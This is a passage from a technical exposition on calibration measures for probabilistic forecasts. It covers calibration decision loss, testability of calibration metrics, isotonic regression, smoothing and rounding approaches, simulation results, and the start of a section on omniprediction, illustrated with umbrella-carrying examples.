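If a predictor is only approximately calibrated, each guarantee needs an approximate version. We can turn the absence of surprises into a test. Suppose all payoffs are between 0 and 1. The test takes a prediction $p$ and an outcome $y$ and outputs $u(a^*(p), y)$, the payoff of a person who best responds to $p$. Its distinguishing advantage is the difference between the average payoff this person gets and the average payoff the predictions lead them to expect. In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and colleagues call a predictor *decision OI* if it passes such tests up to a small tolerance.

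Like every test that sees only the prediction and the outcome, this one has a weight, namely

$$w(v) = u(a^*(v), 1) - u(a^*(v), 0),$$

which is how much more the chosen action pays in rain than in dry weather. For the commuter, the weight is −1 below the threshold and 1 above it. The timid forecaster's predictions are 0.2 too high on calm days and 0.2 too low on windy days, so the advantage is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot (-1) \cdot (0.2 - 0.4) + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot (0.8 - 0.6) = 0.2.$$

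This is the difference between the 0.80 the commuter gets and the 0.60 the commuter expected.

The weight of such a test never decreases as the prediction rises, because a higher chance of rain favours actions that do relatively well in rain. Interval weights are therefore sufficient. Suppose the total error of the predictions in any interval is at most $\varepsilon$. A weight that jumps from −1 to 1 at a threshold divides the predictions into two intervals, so its advantage is at most $2\varepsilon$. Every non-decreasing weight between −1 and 1 is an average of such jumps, counting the constants −1 and 1 as jumps at the ends of the range. The surprise in every decision task is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$, however many actions the task has.

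### Calibration decision loss

Relaxing the absence of regret leads to a different measure. For a decision task $T$, the loss from miscalibration is the difference between the best rule based on the predictions and the best response:

$$L_T(p) = \max_r\, \mathbb{E}[u(r(p), y^*)] - \mathbb{E}[u(a^*(p), y^*)].$$

The best rule treats each prediction $v$ as if it were the outcome frequency $q$ among the cases with that prediction. So $L_T(p)$ is also what the decision maker would gain from replacing every prediction with its outcome frequency. In the table, this replacement turns the timid and the overconfident forecaster into the calibrated one. The walker with threshold 0.25 would therefore gain 0.10 on average from replacing the timid forecaster's predictions, and the walker with threshold 0.1 would gain 0.05 on average from replacing the overconfident forecaster's.

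Hu and Wu define the *calibration decision loss* (CDL) as the largest value of $L_T(p)$ over all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. The restriction on payoffs only fixes the unit, since doubling every payoff would double the loss. The tasks can have any number of actions, even infinitely many. If a predictor has a CDL of 0.01, someone with payoffs in this range can gain at most 0.01 on average by reinterpreting the predictions instead of taking them at face value.

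CDL is also the largest *swap regret* of any such decision maker. Swap regret, a term from game theory, is the most one could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another, for example by leaving the umbrella at home whenever one carried it. In a given task, swapping actions is less flexible than choosing a new action for every prediction, because two predictions may lead to the same action. But Hu and Wu show that the largest possible gain across all tasks is the same either way. One can rewrite any task so that the actions are the predictions themselves, and then the two kinds of change are the same.

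Like the ECE, CDL is sensitive to tiny changes in the predictions. In an earlier example, a predictor assigned 0.499 to cases whose outcome was always 0 and 0.501 to equally common cases whose outcome was always 1. A second commuter, who finds umbrellas slightly annoying, might get 0.96 instead of 1 for carrying one in the rain. This commuter's threshold is about 0.51, so they never carry an umbrella and their average payoff is 0.50. Carrying it whenever the forecast is 0.501 would bring 0.98, so the loss is 0.48. If both predictions were exactly 1/2, the payoff would still be 0.50 but the loss would be zero. The tiny change in the predictions therefore raises the loss without lowering the commuter's payoff.

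### The loss as a divergence

Gopalan and Hu show that the loss in any task measures how far apart the real pairs $(p, y^*)$ and the simulated pairs $(p, y^p)$ are. To see this, draw a graph with the chance of rain on the horizontal axis and the average payoff on the vertical axis. Each action is a straight line, which runs from its payoff in dry weather on the left to its payoff in rain on the right. The best achievable payoff at each point is the height of the highest line,

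$$\varphi(v) = \max_a\, \big[(1-v)\,u(a,0) + v\,u(a,1)\big].$$

A maximum of straight lines is a convex function, meaning that its slope never decreases. The best response to the prediction $v$ is the line that touches $\varphi$ at $v$, and its slope is the weight $w(v)$ of the test for surprises. If the outcome frequency is really $q$, the decision maker gets the height of this line at $q$, which is $\varphi(v) + w(v)(q - v)$, but could have had $\varphi(q)$. The loss on these cases is the difference,

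$$D_\varphi(q \,\|\, v) = \varphi(q) - \varphi(v) - w(v)\,(q - v).$$

This expression is the *Bregman divergence* of $q$ from $v$, the gap at $q$ between a convex curve and the line that touches it at $v$. It is never negative, and it is zero if $q = v$. For the payoff $1 - (a-y)^2$, it equals $(q-v)^2$.

Unlike an ordinary distance, a Bregman divergence can change when you swap its arguments. If the forecast is 0.45 and it rains on 90 percent of the days with that forecast, the commuter leaves the umbrella at home and gets a payoff of 0.10 instead of 0.90, a loss of 0.80. If the forecast is 0.90 and it rains on 45 percent of the days with that forecast, the commuter carries the umbrella and gets a payoff of 0.45 instead of 0.55, a loss of 0.10.

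Averaging over all cases gives

$$L_T(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_\varphi(q(p) \,\|\, p)\big],$$

where $q(p)$ is the outcome frequency among cases with the same prediction. Among the pairs with prediction $v$, the outcome is 1 with probability $q(v)$ in the real world and $v$ in the simulated one, so this formula compares the two worlds one prediction at a time. ECE and the earth mover's distance compare the same two distributions, but only the Bregman divergence depends on somebody's payoffs.

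### Why two actions are nearly enough

CDL is a maximum over all decision tasks, which seems hopeless to search. But tasks with two actions and a single threshold come close to the worst case. Kleinberg and colleagues give a short argument, in terms of proper losses, that also works here. If a task has finitely many actions, the graph of $\varphi$ consists of straight pieces that meet at thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_k$, where the best response changes. We can write any such function as

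$$\varphi(v) = \text{a straight line} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\,|v - t_i|,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is half the increase in slope at $t_i$. The slope is the difference between two payoffs in the range from 0 to 1, so it stays between −1 and 1, and the $\lambda_i$ add up to at most 1. The straight line contributes nothing to the divergence, because it is its own tangent. Each function $|v - t|$ belongs to a task with two actions and threshold $t$. Let $L_t(p)$ be the loss in this task. Then

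$$L_T(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, L_{t_i}(p),$$

which cannot exceed the largest of the $L_{t_i}(p)$. Tasks with infinitely many actions obey the same bound, since finitely many actions can approximate them.

Suppose a gambler can bet on rain, bet on dry weather, or keep a sure 0.61. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. The gambler bets on dry weather if the forecast is below 0.39, bets on rain if it is above 0.61, and keeps the 0.61 otherwise. The slope of the gambler's best expected payoff, as a function of the forecast, rises from −1 to 0 at the first threshold and from 0 to 1 at the second, so both thresholds have $\lambda = 1/2$. With the timid forecaster, the gambler never bets and gets 0.61 a day. Betting on dry weather on calm days and on rain on windy days would bring 0.80, so the loss is 0.19. $L_{0.39}$ and $L_{0.61}$ are also 0.19 each, so their average equals the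 gambler's loss.

The two-action task for $|v - t|$ has payoffs of $t - y$ for one action and $y - t$ for the other. For $t = 0.39$ they range from −0.61 to 0.61, a span of 1.22. Fitting them between 0 and 1 requires dividing by 1.22, which reduces the loss from 0.19 to about 0.16. So with payoffs between 0 and 1, the gambler with three actions loses more than anyone with two actions and one of these thresholds. The span is 1 for $t = 1/2$ and approaches 2 as $t$ approaches 0 or 1. Hu and Wu conclude that the worst two-action task always reaches at least half of the CDL. Gopalan and colleagues instead limit how much each action's payoff may differ between the two outcomes. With a limit of 1, no division is necessary and two-action tasks give the worst case exactly.

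### CDL and the expected calibration error

CDL and ECE are related by

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{CDL} \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{ECE}.$$

The lower bound comes from the task with payoff $1 - (a-y)^2$, where the loss is the average of $(p - q(p))^2$. The ECE is the average of $|p - q(p)|$, and an average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the loss is at least the square of the ECE.

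We can prove the upper bound by adapting the proof that a calibrated predictor leaves no regret. ECE is the largest advantage of any test that uses only the prediction and the outcome, and a payoff between 0 and 1 is the score of such a test. A rule's average payoff therefore differs between the real and simulated worlds by at most the ECE. The proof compares the two worlds twice, once for the competing rule and once for the best response, so no rule can beat the best response by more than $2\,\mathrm{ECE}$.

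Gopalan and Hu give two predictors that show how much CDL can vary for the same ECE. In both, every forecast is off by $\varepsilon$, here 0.05.

One predictor always forecasts a 1/2 chance of rain, but it rains on 55 percent of days. This forecast makes the commuter indifferent between carrying an umbrella and leaving it at home. If the commuter leaves it at home, the payoff is 0.45, when carrying it would give 0.55. The loss of 0.10 is the most the upper bound allows.

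The other predictor has forecasts spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, each 0.05 too high. On days with a forecast of 0.63, for example, it rains 58 percent of the time. In a two-action task with threshold $t$, a forecast causes a mistake only if it is above $t$ while the true frequency is below $t$. This happens for forecasts between $t$ and $t + 0.05$, which make up 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 percent, of all cases. By the divergence for $|v - t|$, a mistake costs twice the distance from the true frequency to the threshold. That is 0.10 for a forecast right at the threshold, nothing for one that is 0.05 higher, and 0.05 on average. The total is

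$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \cdot 0.05 \approx 0.0026.$$

No other task can cost more, so the CDL is at most 0.0026. It is also at least 0.0025, the square of the ECE.

| | Always 1/2 | Spread over the range |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cases with a mistaken action, at the worst threshold | 100% | 5.3% |
| Average loss per mistake | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| CDL | 0.10 | 0.0025 to 0.0026 |

ECE counts the error of every forecast, while a decision maker is harmed only by errors that move a forecast across a threshold. If all forecasts lie next to one threshold, as with the constant forecast, every error can do this. If the forecasts are spread out, only a few are close to any given threshold. Someone with many actions has many thresholds and will make mistakes more often, but the $\lambda_i$ add up to at most 1, so each mistake does less harm.

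Hu and Wu use this difference to show that a forecaster facing an adversary can reduce CDL faster than ECE, a result we discuss in a later section. We knew the outcome frequencies in these examples, but estimating CDL from a sample is harder, as the next section discusses.

### Which rules the guarantee covers

Whether a decision maker has regrets depends on which rules we compare with best responding to the predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it with the best single action, such as carrying the umbrella every day. Miscalibrated predictors can also meet this weaker standard. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who says 1/4 on days when it never rains and 3/4 on equally common days when it always rains. Anyone who best responds to these forecasts does at least as well as they would by taking the same action every day. But the walker whose threshold is 0.1 carries the umbrella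 every day, and could avoid carrying it on dry days, without ever getting wet, by leaving it at home whenever the forecast is 1/4.

Calibration guarantees no regret relative to any rule based only on the prediction, but not relative to rules that use other information. In the example with calm and windy days, a forecaster who says 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated. The commuter expects an average payoff of 0.50 and gets it, so there is no surprise. There is also no regret, since any rule based only on this forecast prescribes the same action every day. But a commuter who looked out of the window and carried the umbrella only when it was windy would get 0.80. Guaranteeing no regret relative to rules that use such information takes more than calibration, and a later section explains how much more.

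Both guarantees are also averages over everyone who gets the same prediction, so they can fail within a group, as they do for the patients in $G$ in the survival program example.

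## Can the promise to decision makers be checked from data?

A low CDL guarantees small regret to everyone with payoffs between 0 and 1, but decision makers can rely on this only if someone has checked from past cases that the CDL is low. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call a measure *actionable* if a small value limits how much people who act on the predictions can lose from miscalibration, and *testable* if it can be estimated reliably from a finite sample. CDL and ECE are actionable but not testable, while smooth calibration error is testable but not actionable by itself.

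### A perfect forecaster with a large measured loss

Bairaktari and colleagues show with an example that the two requirements conflict. A forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and each one is the true probability of its outcome. The decision task has the payoff $1 - (a-y)^2$, so the best response to a forecast $p$ is the action $p$. Since the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the CDL is 0.

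Now we compute the loss on a sample of $T$ days. The forecasts come from a continuous range, so no two days have the same forecast. A rule can therefore map each forecast to the outcome on the one day it was made, which gives a payoff of 1 every day. Best responding falls short of this by $(p-y)^2$, which is at least $(1/3)^2 = 1/9$ on every day and about 0.24 on average. More data does not shrink this gap, because every new day brings a new forecast.

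The sample is itself a distribution of forecasts and outcomes, so a measure that bounds the regret of best responding for every distribution must be at least 1/9 on this sample. Such a measure therefore cannot approach 0 as the sample from a perfectly calibrated forecaster grows.

This argument concerns measures computed directly on the sample, but other estimators fail too. The loss in this task is the average squared gap between a forecast and its outcome frequency. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state that if the possible forecasts include an interval around 1/2, any estimator of this loss has a worst-case bias of at least 1/8, whatever the sample size.

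Their own method detects part of the loss. It sorts the cases by forecast, multiplies each error $y - p$ by the next one in the list, and averages the products. Neighbouring cases have almost the same forecast but separate outcomes, so for a calibrated forecaster the products average zero. With 10,000 cases, there is a 95 percent chance that the result is within about 0.03 of its expected value, which never exceeds the true loss. A large result is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but a small one is reassuring only if the gap between forecast and outcome frequency doesn't vary sharply between nearby forecasts, which a sample cannot confirm.

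Without such an assumption about nature, we have to weaken the promise to decision makers. We can compare them with fewer alternative rules, or change how they respond to the forecasts, by adding noise or rounding.

### Fewer alternative rules

CDL compares the best response with every possible rule, including absurd ones. Rossellini and colleagues remark that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent. They restrict the comparison to *monotone* rules, which in this example are rules with a single cutoff.

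For these rules, it is enough to know the largest total error of the predictions in any interval. This is the error for interval weights from the section on measurement, and Rossellini and colleagues call it the *cutoff calibration error*. Suppose needlessly carrying an umbrella costs $\tau$ and getting wet costs $1-\tau$, as for the walker with the threshold $\tau = 0.1$. Compared with leaving the umbrella at home, carrying it saves $y - \tau$. Suppose an alternative rule has a lower cutoff $s$. It differs from the best response only on the interval $I$ of forecasts from $s$ up to $\tau$, where $p < \tau$, so its advantage is

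$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[p \in I]\,(y^* - \tau)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[p \in I]\,(y^* - p)\big] \;\le\; \text{cutoff error}.$$

The same argument works for a higher cutoff. Rossellini and colleagues prove a bound of twice the cutoff error, which also covers rules for carrying the umbrella only when the forecast is below some value. The error of an estimate from $T$ cases shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

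Considering only monotone rules can hide a large loss. Suppose a predictor makes 100 equally common forecasts, all within 0.001 of 1/2, and that in order of size they alternate between days when it never rains and days when it always rains. The errors nearly cancel in any interval, so the cutoff error is only about 0.005. The commuter, who gets 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, averages 0.50. Learning the pattern would raise that average to 1, but no monotone rule would raise it by more than about 0.01.

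Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone rules capture only a general bias up or down, not over- or underconfidence. This seems too harsh, because replacing the timid forecaster's 0.4 with 0.2 and 0.6 with 0.8 is a monotone correction. The alternating pattern is a better example of what monotone rules miss. They also cite a result by Roth and Shi that helps people who have few actions to choose from. If these people can only swap one action for another, their regret is at most a constant times the number of actions times the cutoff error, whether or not the swap is monotone. Each action is the best response on one interval of forecasts, so swapping it changes behaviour on that whole interval.

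### Which classes of rules can be checked?

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues answer this question for a wide range of classes of rules for changing forecasts. A rule $\kappa$ replaces each forecast $p$ with $\kappa(p)$, and the decision maker best responds to $\kappa(p)$. The CDL *relative to a class* is the most that any decision maker could gain by using a rule from that class. The theory covers classes that include the rule $\kappa(p) = p$ and are closed under shifts of the rules along either axis.

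The class's *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, determines the sample size. For someone with a threshold of 1/2, the only thing that matters about a rule $\kappa$ is which forecasts $p$ have $\kappa(p)$ at least 1/2. A class *shatters* a set of forecasts if, for every way of dividing the set into two parts, some rule in the class is at least 1/2 on the first part and below 1/2 on the second. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class of non-decreasing rules has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single forecast between 0 and 1 but no pair, because a non-decreasing rule can't be at least 1/2 at the lower forecast and below 1/2 at the higher one.

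If the VC dimension is $d$, about $d/\varepsilon^2$ cases are enough to estimate the relative CDL to within $\varepsilon$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Distinguishing perfect calibration from a relative CDL of 1/8 takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ cases. The proof uses two worlds like those that made ECE hard to estimate. In the world where outcomes are fixed in advance, a class that shatters the forecasts contains a rule that exploits those outcomes.

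Rules that change slowly are impossible to check. Given 100 forecasts spaced 0.002 apart, a rule can take the value 0.499 or 0.501 at each of them, in any pattern, without its slope exceeding 1. The same construction works for any number of forecasts if the forecasts and the two values are moved closer together, so 1-Lipschitz rules have infinite VC dimension. Slowly changing *weights* make the smooth calibration error easy to estimate, but a slowly changing rule can still change the action completely by moving a forecast from 0.499 to 0.501. For decision makers whose payoffs also change slowly with the forecast, this difficulty disappears, and the smooth calibration error bounds what they could gain from slowly changing rules.

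Gopalan and colleagues handle a class that goes well beyond monotone rules, in which each rule is at or above any given threshold on at most $r$ separate intervals. About $r/\varepsilon^2$ cases are enough for this class, again ignoring logarithms, and the computation is efficient. They also show that, up to constants, the CDL relative to non-decreasing rules lies between the square of the cutoff error and the cutoff error. So if the cutoff error is large, some decision maker would gain from a monotone correction.

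### Isotonic regression and binning

These results also give guarantees for two common ways of correcting a predictor. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing rule with the smallest squared error on past cases, usually with an algorithm from 1955 called Pool Adjacent Violators. The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and starts with the outcomes as corrected values. Whenever a value is at least as high as the next one, it merges the two groups and gives them their average. Suppose the outcomes of five days, in order of forecast, are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Merging the second and third days gives 0.5 for both. This is higher than the fourth day's 0, so the algorithm merges again, which gives

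$$0,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac13,\ 1.$$

Gopalan and colleagues prove that the result is the best non-decreasing rule on the sample for *every* proper loss, not just squared error. The proof uses the fact that moving a prediction towards the true frequency never increases a proper loss. If a non-decreasing rule gives different values to two neighbouring groups whose averages are in the wrong order, both values can therefore move to a common value without increasing either group's loss. With about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, up to logarithmic factors, the corrected forecasts perform within $\varepsilon$ of the best non-decreasing correction in every decision task, including on new cases.

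Rossellini and colleagues give a finite-sample bound on the cutoff error after isotonic regression. They also show that Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the forecasts, can leave a cutoff error that doesn't vanish no matter how much data there is.

The other method, *uniform-mass binning*, divides the forecasts into bins with about equally many cases and replaces each forecast with the outcome frequency in its bin. Gopalan and colleagues compare it with rules that, for any given threshold, are above it on at most $r$ intervals. Such a rule can cross the threshold in at most $2r$ bins, which together hold few cases if the bins are small. In every other bin, the rule always leads to the same action, and the bin's outcome frequency leads to an action at least as good, apart from sampling error. The guarantee requires about $r^2/\varepsilon^4$ cases. For $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon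 = 0.1$, that is 10,000, compared with 100 for isotonic regression, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the guarantee also covers rules that are not monotone.

### Adding noise to the forecasts

The second approach allows every decision rule but adds noise to the forecast before people respond to it. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* with three predictors for a world where half of all days are certain to be dry and the other half certain to be rainy. The commuter carries an umbrella if the forecast is at least 0.5. In the last column, the commuter first adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each forecast.

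| Predictor | Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | Commuter's payoff | Payoff with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.499 | 0.501 | 1 | 0.505 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.495 |

The good and bad predictors both have a smooth calibration error of about 0.0005. A predictor with a tiny smooth calibration error can therefore give the commuter the worst possible payoff and a regret of 1, because the commuter could have done the opposite every day. Noise makes all three predictors nearly equivalent to the uniform one, which protects the commuter from the bad predictor but removes almost all the benefit of the good one.

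For the general bound, let the noise $z$ be uniform between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, and take any rule for choosing an action from the noisy forecast. Let $w(v)$ be the chosen action's payoff in rain minus its payoff in dry weather when the noisy forecast is $v$. Averaging over the noise replaces $w$ by its mean over a window of width $2\sigma$ around $p$. If $p$ moves by $\delta$, a fraction $\delta/(2\sigma)$ of the window changes, so the mean changes by at most $\delta/\sigma$. The averaged weight therefore has slope at most $1/\sigma$, even where $w$ jumps, and its advantage is at most $\mathrm{smCE}/\sigma$.

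Now compare the real world with a simulated one in which the *noisy* forecast is the true probability. The noise shifts the chance of rain by at most $\sigma/2$ on average, so the payoff of any rule differs between the two worlds by at most $\mathrm{smCE}/\sigma + \sigma/2$. In the simulated world, best responding to the noisy forecast is optimal. As in the proof that calibration leaves no regret, we move to the simulated world and back. For payoffs between 0 and 1 this gives

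$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \sigma + \frac{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}{\sigma}.$$

More noise smooths the weights but makes the forecasts less accurate. The best compromise is $\sigma = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}$, where the bound is $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}$. For the predictors in the table, this gives noise of about 0.03 and regret of at most about 0.06.

The alternative rule must use the noisy forecasts as well. If it could use the bad predictor's original forecasts, it could replace $p$ by $1-p$, which turns the bad predictor into the good one, and get a payoff of 1, while the commuter with noise gets 0.495. No bound on this gap that shrinks with the smooth calibration error could hold. When both rules use forecasts with noise of up to 0.1, the best possible rule gets only 0.505. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any information in the fine digits of a forecast.

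The idea of adding noise comes from Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*. They compared the noisy forecasts with nearby calibrated predictors, and Gopalan and colleagues extended the guarantee to arbitrary rules. Hartline, Wu and Yang also showed that no way of responding to the forecasts can avoid the square root. Bairaktari and colleagues simplify the argument to two worlds, which we can illustrate with numbers:

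- In one world, the forecasts 0.49 and 0.51 are equally common, and it rains on half the days with either forecast.
- In the other, the forecast is always 0.49, and it rains on 48.99 percent of days.

The smooth calibration error is 0.0001 in both worlds. Suppose someone gets 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain, 0.99 for leaving it at home on a dry day and 0 otherwise. Carrying it is better in the first world and leaving it at home in the second, so someone who sees a forecast of 0.49 without knowing which world they are in must risk a mistake. Even if they randomize as well as possible, their average loss in one of the worlds is at least about 0.002, or 20 times the smooth calibration error.

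The square root also makes the guarantee harder to check. The smooth calibration error of a calibrated predictor on $T$ cases is about $T^{-1/2}$, so its square root is about $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, an auditor with 10,000 cases can certify a regret bound of about 0.1, rather than the 0.01 it would be without the square root.

### Responding to rounded forecasts

For any single forecast, adding uniform noise has the same effect as rounding to a randomly shifted grid with spacing $2\sigma$. Decision makers could also round to a fixed grid. Bairaktari and colleagues argue that low regret is the goal and the response is only a way to achieve it, so one should change the response before weakening the goal. Decision makers control how they respond, but they can't easily verify that only monotone rules matter.

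Binned ECE already works this way if people best respond to the rounded forecast. With $m$ bins, rounding causes an error of about $1/m$, and chance adds an error of about $\sqrt{m/T}$. Choosing $m = T^{1/3}$ makes the two equal and gives a total error of about $T^{-1/3}$, which was the best known rate before 2026.

Bairaktari and colleagues improve on this with the *soft-binned calibration decision loss* (SCDL). They compute it as follows.

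1. Choose a grid of multiples of $1/m$. Round each forecast randomly to one of its two neighbours on the grid so that its average stays the same. With $m = 4$, for example, 0.3 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2.
2. For each grid point $j/m$, let $\pi_j$ be the share of cases that land there and $q_j$ their outcome frequency.
3. Writing $x_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, compute
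$$\mathrm{SCDL}_m = \max_i \Big[\sum_{j \le i} \pi_j\Big(q_j - \frac{i+1}{m}\Big)_+ + \sum_{j > i} \pi_j\Big(\frac{i}{m} - q_j\Big)_+\Big].$$
4. Among $m = 2, 4, 8, \dots$, choose the one that minimizes the larger of $\mathrm{SCDL}_m$ and $1/m$. That minimum is the SCDL.

Step 3 measures the loss from being on the wrong side of a threshold between $i/m$ and $(i+1)/m$. The first sum covers forecasts below the threshold whose outcome frequency is above it, and the second covers the reverse. The gap of $1/m$ between the two cutoffs excludes errors that rounding alone can cause, so a perfectly calibrated predictor has an SCDL of 0. Step 4 balances this rounding error against the measured loss.

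The good predictor, which forecasts 0.499 and 0.501, has an SCDL of $1/64$, or about 0.016. At $m = 64$, 93.6 percent of the forecasts round to exactly 1/2, where half the outcomes are 1. The rest round to the neighbouring grid points and contribute 0.015 to $\mathrm{SCDL}_m$. A finer grid would separate the two forecasts more often, raising $\mathrm{SCDL}_m$ to 0.031 at $m = 128$. Without rounding, the forecasts have a CDL of nearly 1/2.

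To use the guarantee, a decision maker rounds each forecast to the grid that the SCDL indicates and best responds to the result. The regret is then at most four times the SCDL, which is 0.0625 here. This bound covers every way of swapping the chosen actions, including non-monotone swaps, and tasks with any number of actions. But the alternative actions depend only on the rounded forecasts, so this approach, like adding noise, discards the forecasts' fine digits.

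The sampling error is smaller than for binned ECE because most bins don't contribute to it. Hu and Wu found that, for a calibrated predictor, a chance error in a bin's outcome frequency adds to the loss only if it moves the frequency across the threshold. Frequencies are off by about $\sqrt{m/T}$, so only about that fraction of the bins is close enough to the threshold. This reduces the total error from $\sqrt{m/T}$ to $m/T$, which equals the rounding error at $m = \sqrt{T}$. Bairaktari and colleagues extend this to miscalibrated predictors and obtain a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors. No measure that solves the problem can have a faster rate, because the fraction of heads in $T$ fair coin flips typically deviates from one half by about $T^{-1/2}$.

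| Measure | What it guarantees | Value for a calibrated predictor on $T$ cases | At $T$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | No regret against any rule | does not shrink | – |
| Cutoff error | Low regret against monotone rules | $T^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 |
| Square root of smCE | Low regret after adding noise | $T^{-1/4}$ | 0.1 |
| Binned ECE | Low regret after rounding | $T^{-1/3}$ | 0.05 |
| SCDL | Low regret after rounding | $T^{-1/2}\log T$ | 0.01 |

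The last column ignores constants and logarithms, which makes the SCDL look better than it should. If we include the logarithm but no constants, its bound becomes smaller than that of binned ECE only at around 20 million cases. The SCDL may still do better on smaller samples in practice, but we can't conclude this from the theory alone.

### Experiments with simulated data

Bairaktari and colleagues therefore also ran simulations, following a design by Rossellini and colleagues. Each case has a number $x$, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and its outcome is 1 with probability

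$$\alpha(1-2x)^2 + (1-\alpha)x.$$

This is a rising line for $\alpha = 0$ and a U-shaped curve for $\alpha = 1$. The predictor is a logistic regression fitted to 500 cases. Its predictions must either always rise or always fall with $x$, so it fits worse as $\alpha$ grows. The table shows the estimated measures, with standard deviations, from 1,000 samples.

| Measure | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
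|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | 0.021 ± 0.014 | 0.028 ± 0.013 | 0.027 ± 0.016 | 0.025 ± 0.016 |
| Cutoff error | 0.030 ± 0.012 | 0.068 ± 0.016 | 0.110 ± 0.016 | 0.136 ± 0.015 |
| Binned ECE, 10 bins | 0.043 ± 0.011 | 0.117 ± 0.015 | 0.140 ± 0.054 | 0.064 ± 0.065 |
| SCDL | 0.016 ± 0.003 | 0.036 ± 0.006 | 0.080 ± 0.014 | 0.076 ± 0.034 |

The SCDL has the smallest standard deviation except at $\alpha = 1$, partly because its values are lower than those of the cutoff error. At $\alpha = 0.8$, its standard deviation is 17.5 percent of its value, compared with 14.5 percent for the cutoff error.

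A second experiment tested how well each measure tracks regret in a single task with a threshold of 0.35, for 200 random values of $\alpha$. The simulated decision makers did not round, although the SCDL's guarantee requires them to. For the fitted predictor, every measure except the smooth calibration error had a high rank correlation with regret. Rossellini and colleagues had similarly found only a noisy relationship between regret and the distance from calibration.

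Bairaktari and colleagues then replaced each forecast $p$ with $1-p$, so that the best correction was no longer monotone. The cutoff error no longer correlated with regret, while the SCDL still correlated moderately. Binned ECE still correlated strongly, so in this test the older measure tracked regret better than the SCDL, the new one.

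## When are decisions as good as those of the best rule in a class?

*Omniprediction* extends the no-regret guarantee from rules that use only the prediction to a chosen class of rules that can use the whole record $x$, such as carrying an umbrella whenever it is windy. The same predictions must work for many losses. For each loss, the best response to the predictions must do at least as well on average as every rule in the class.

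### One predictor for many losses

In *Omnipredictors* (2021), Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues motivate the idea with a program that predicts whether a person has an infectious disease. One official may use the prediction to decide whether the person can go for a walk, and another to decide whether they can work in a nursing home, where a mistake would do far more harm. The usual approach is to train a separate model for each loss, which means going back to the data for every new decision.

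Let $\ell(a, y)$ be the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $a_\ell(v)$ be the best response to the prediction $v$ under this loss. Fix a family $\mathcal{L}$ of losses and a benchmark class $\mathcal{H}$ of rules $h$, each of which chooses an action $h(x)$ from the record. A predictor $p$ is an *omnipredictor* with error $\varepsilon$ if, for every $\ell$ in $\mathcal{L}$ and every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

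$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a_\ell(p(x)), y^*)] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y^*)] + \varepsilon.$$

The Bayes predictor meets this condition with $\varepsilon = 0$ for all losses and all rules. The question is whether a predictor that we can learn is also good enough.

The predictor usually can't be one of the benchmark rules. *Omnipredictors* gives an example in which each case has two positive attributes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the probability of outcome 1 is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. Someone with a threshold of 0.5 should act when $x_1 \ge x_2$, and someone with a threshold of 0.1 should act when $9x_1 \ge x_2$. Both rules are linear, but you can't work out one from the other.

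### The proof in three steps

The proof that calibration leaves no regret went from the real world to the simulated one and back. Gopalan and colleagues use the same route in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, now with benchmark rules that see the case:

1. The best response has nearly the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes, with a difference of at most $\varepsilon_1$.
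2. On simulated outcomes the predictions are the true probabilities, so no rule has a lower average loss than the best response, even if it uses all of $x$.
3. Each benchmark rule has nearly the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes, with a difference of at most $\varepsilon_2$.

Put together, they give

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\ell(a_\ell(p), y^*)] &\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(a_\ell(p), y^p)] + \varepsilon_1 \\
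&\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y^p)] + \varepsilon_1 \\
&\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y^*)] + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.
\end{aligned}$$

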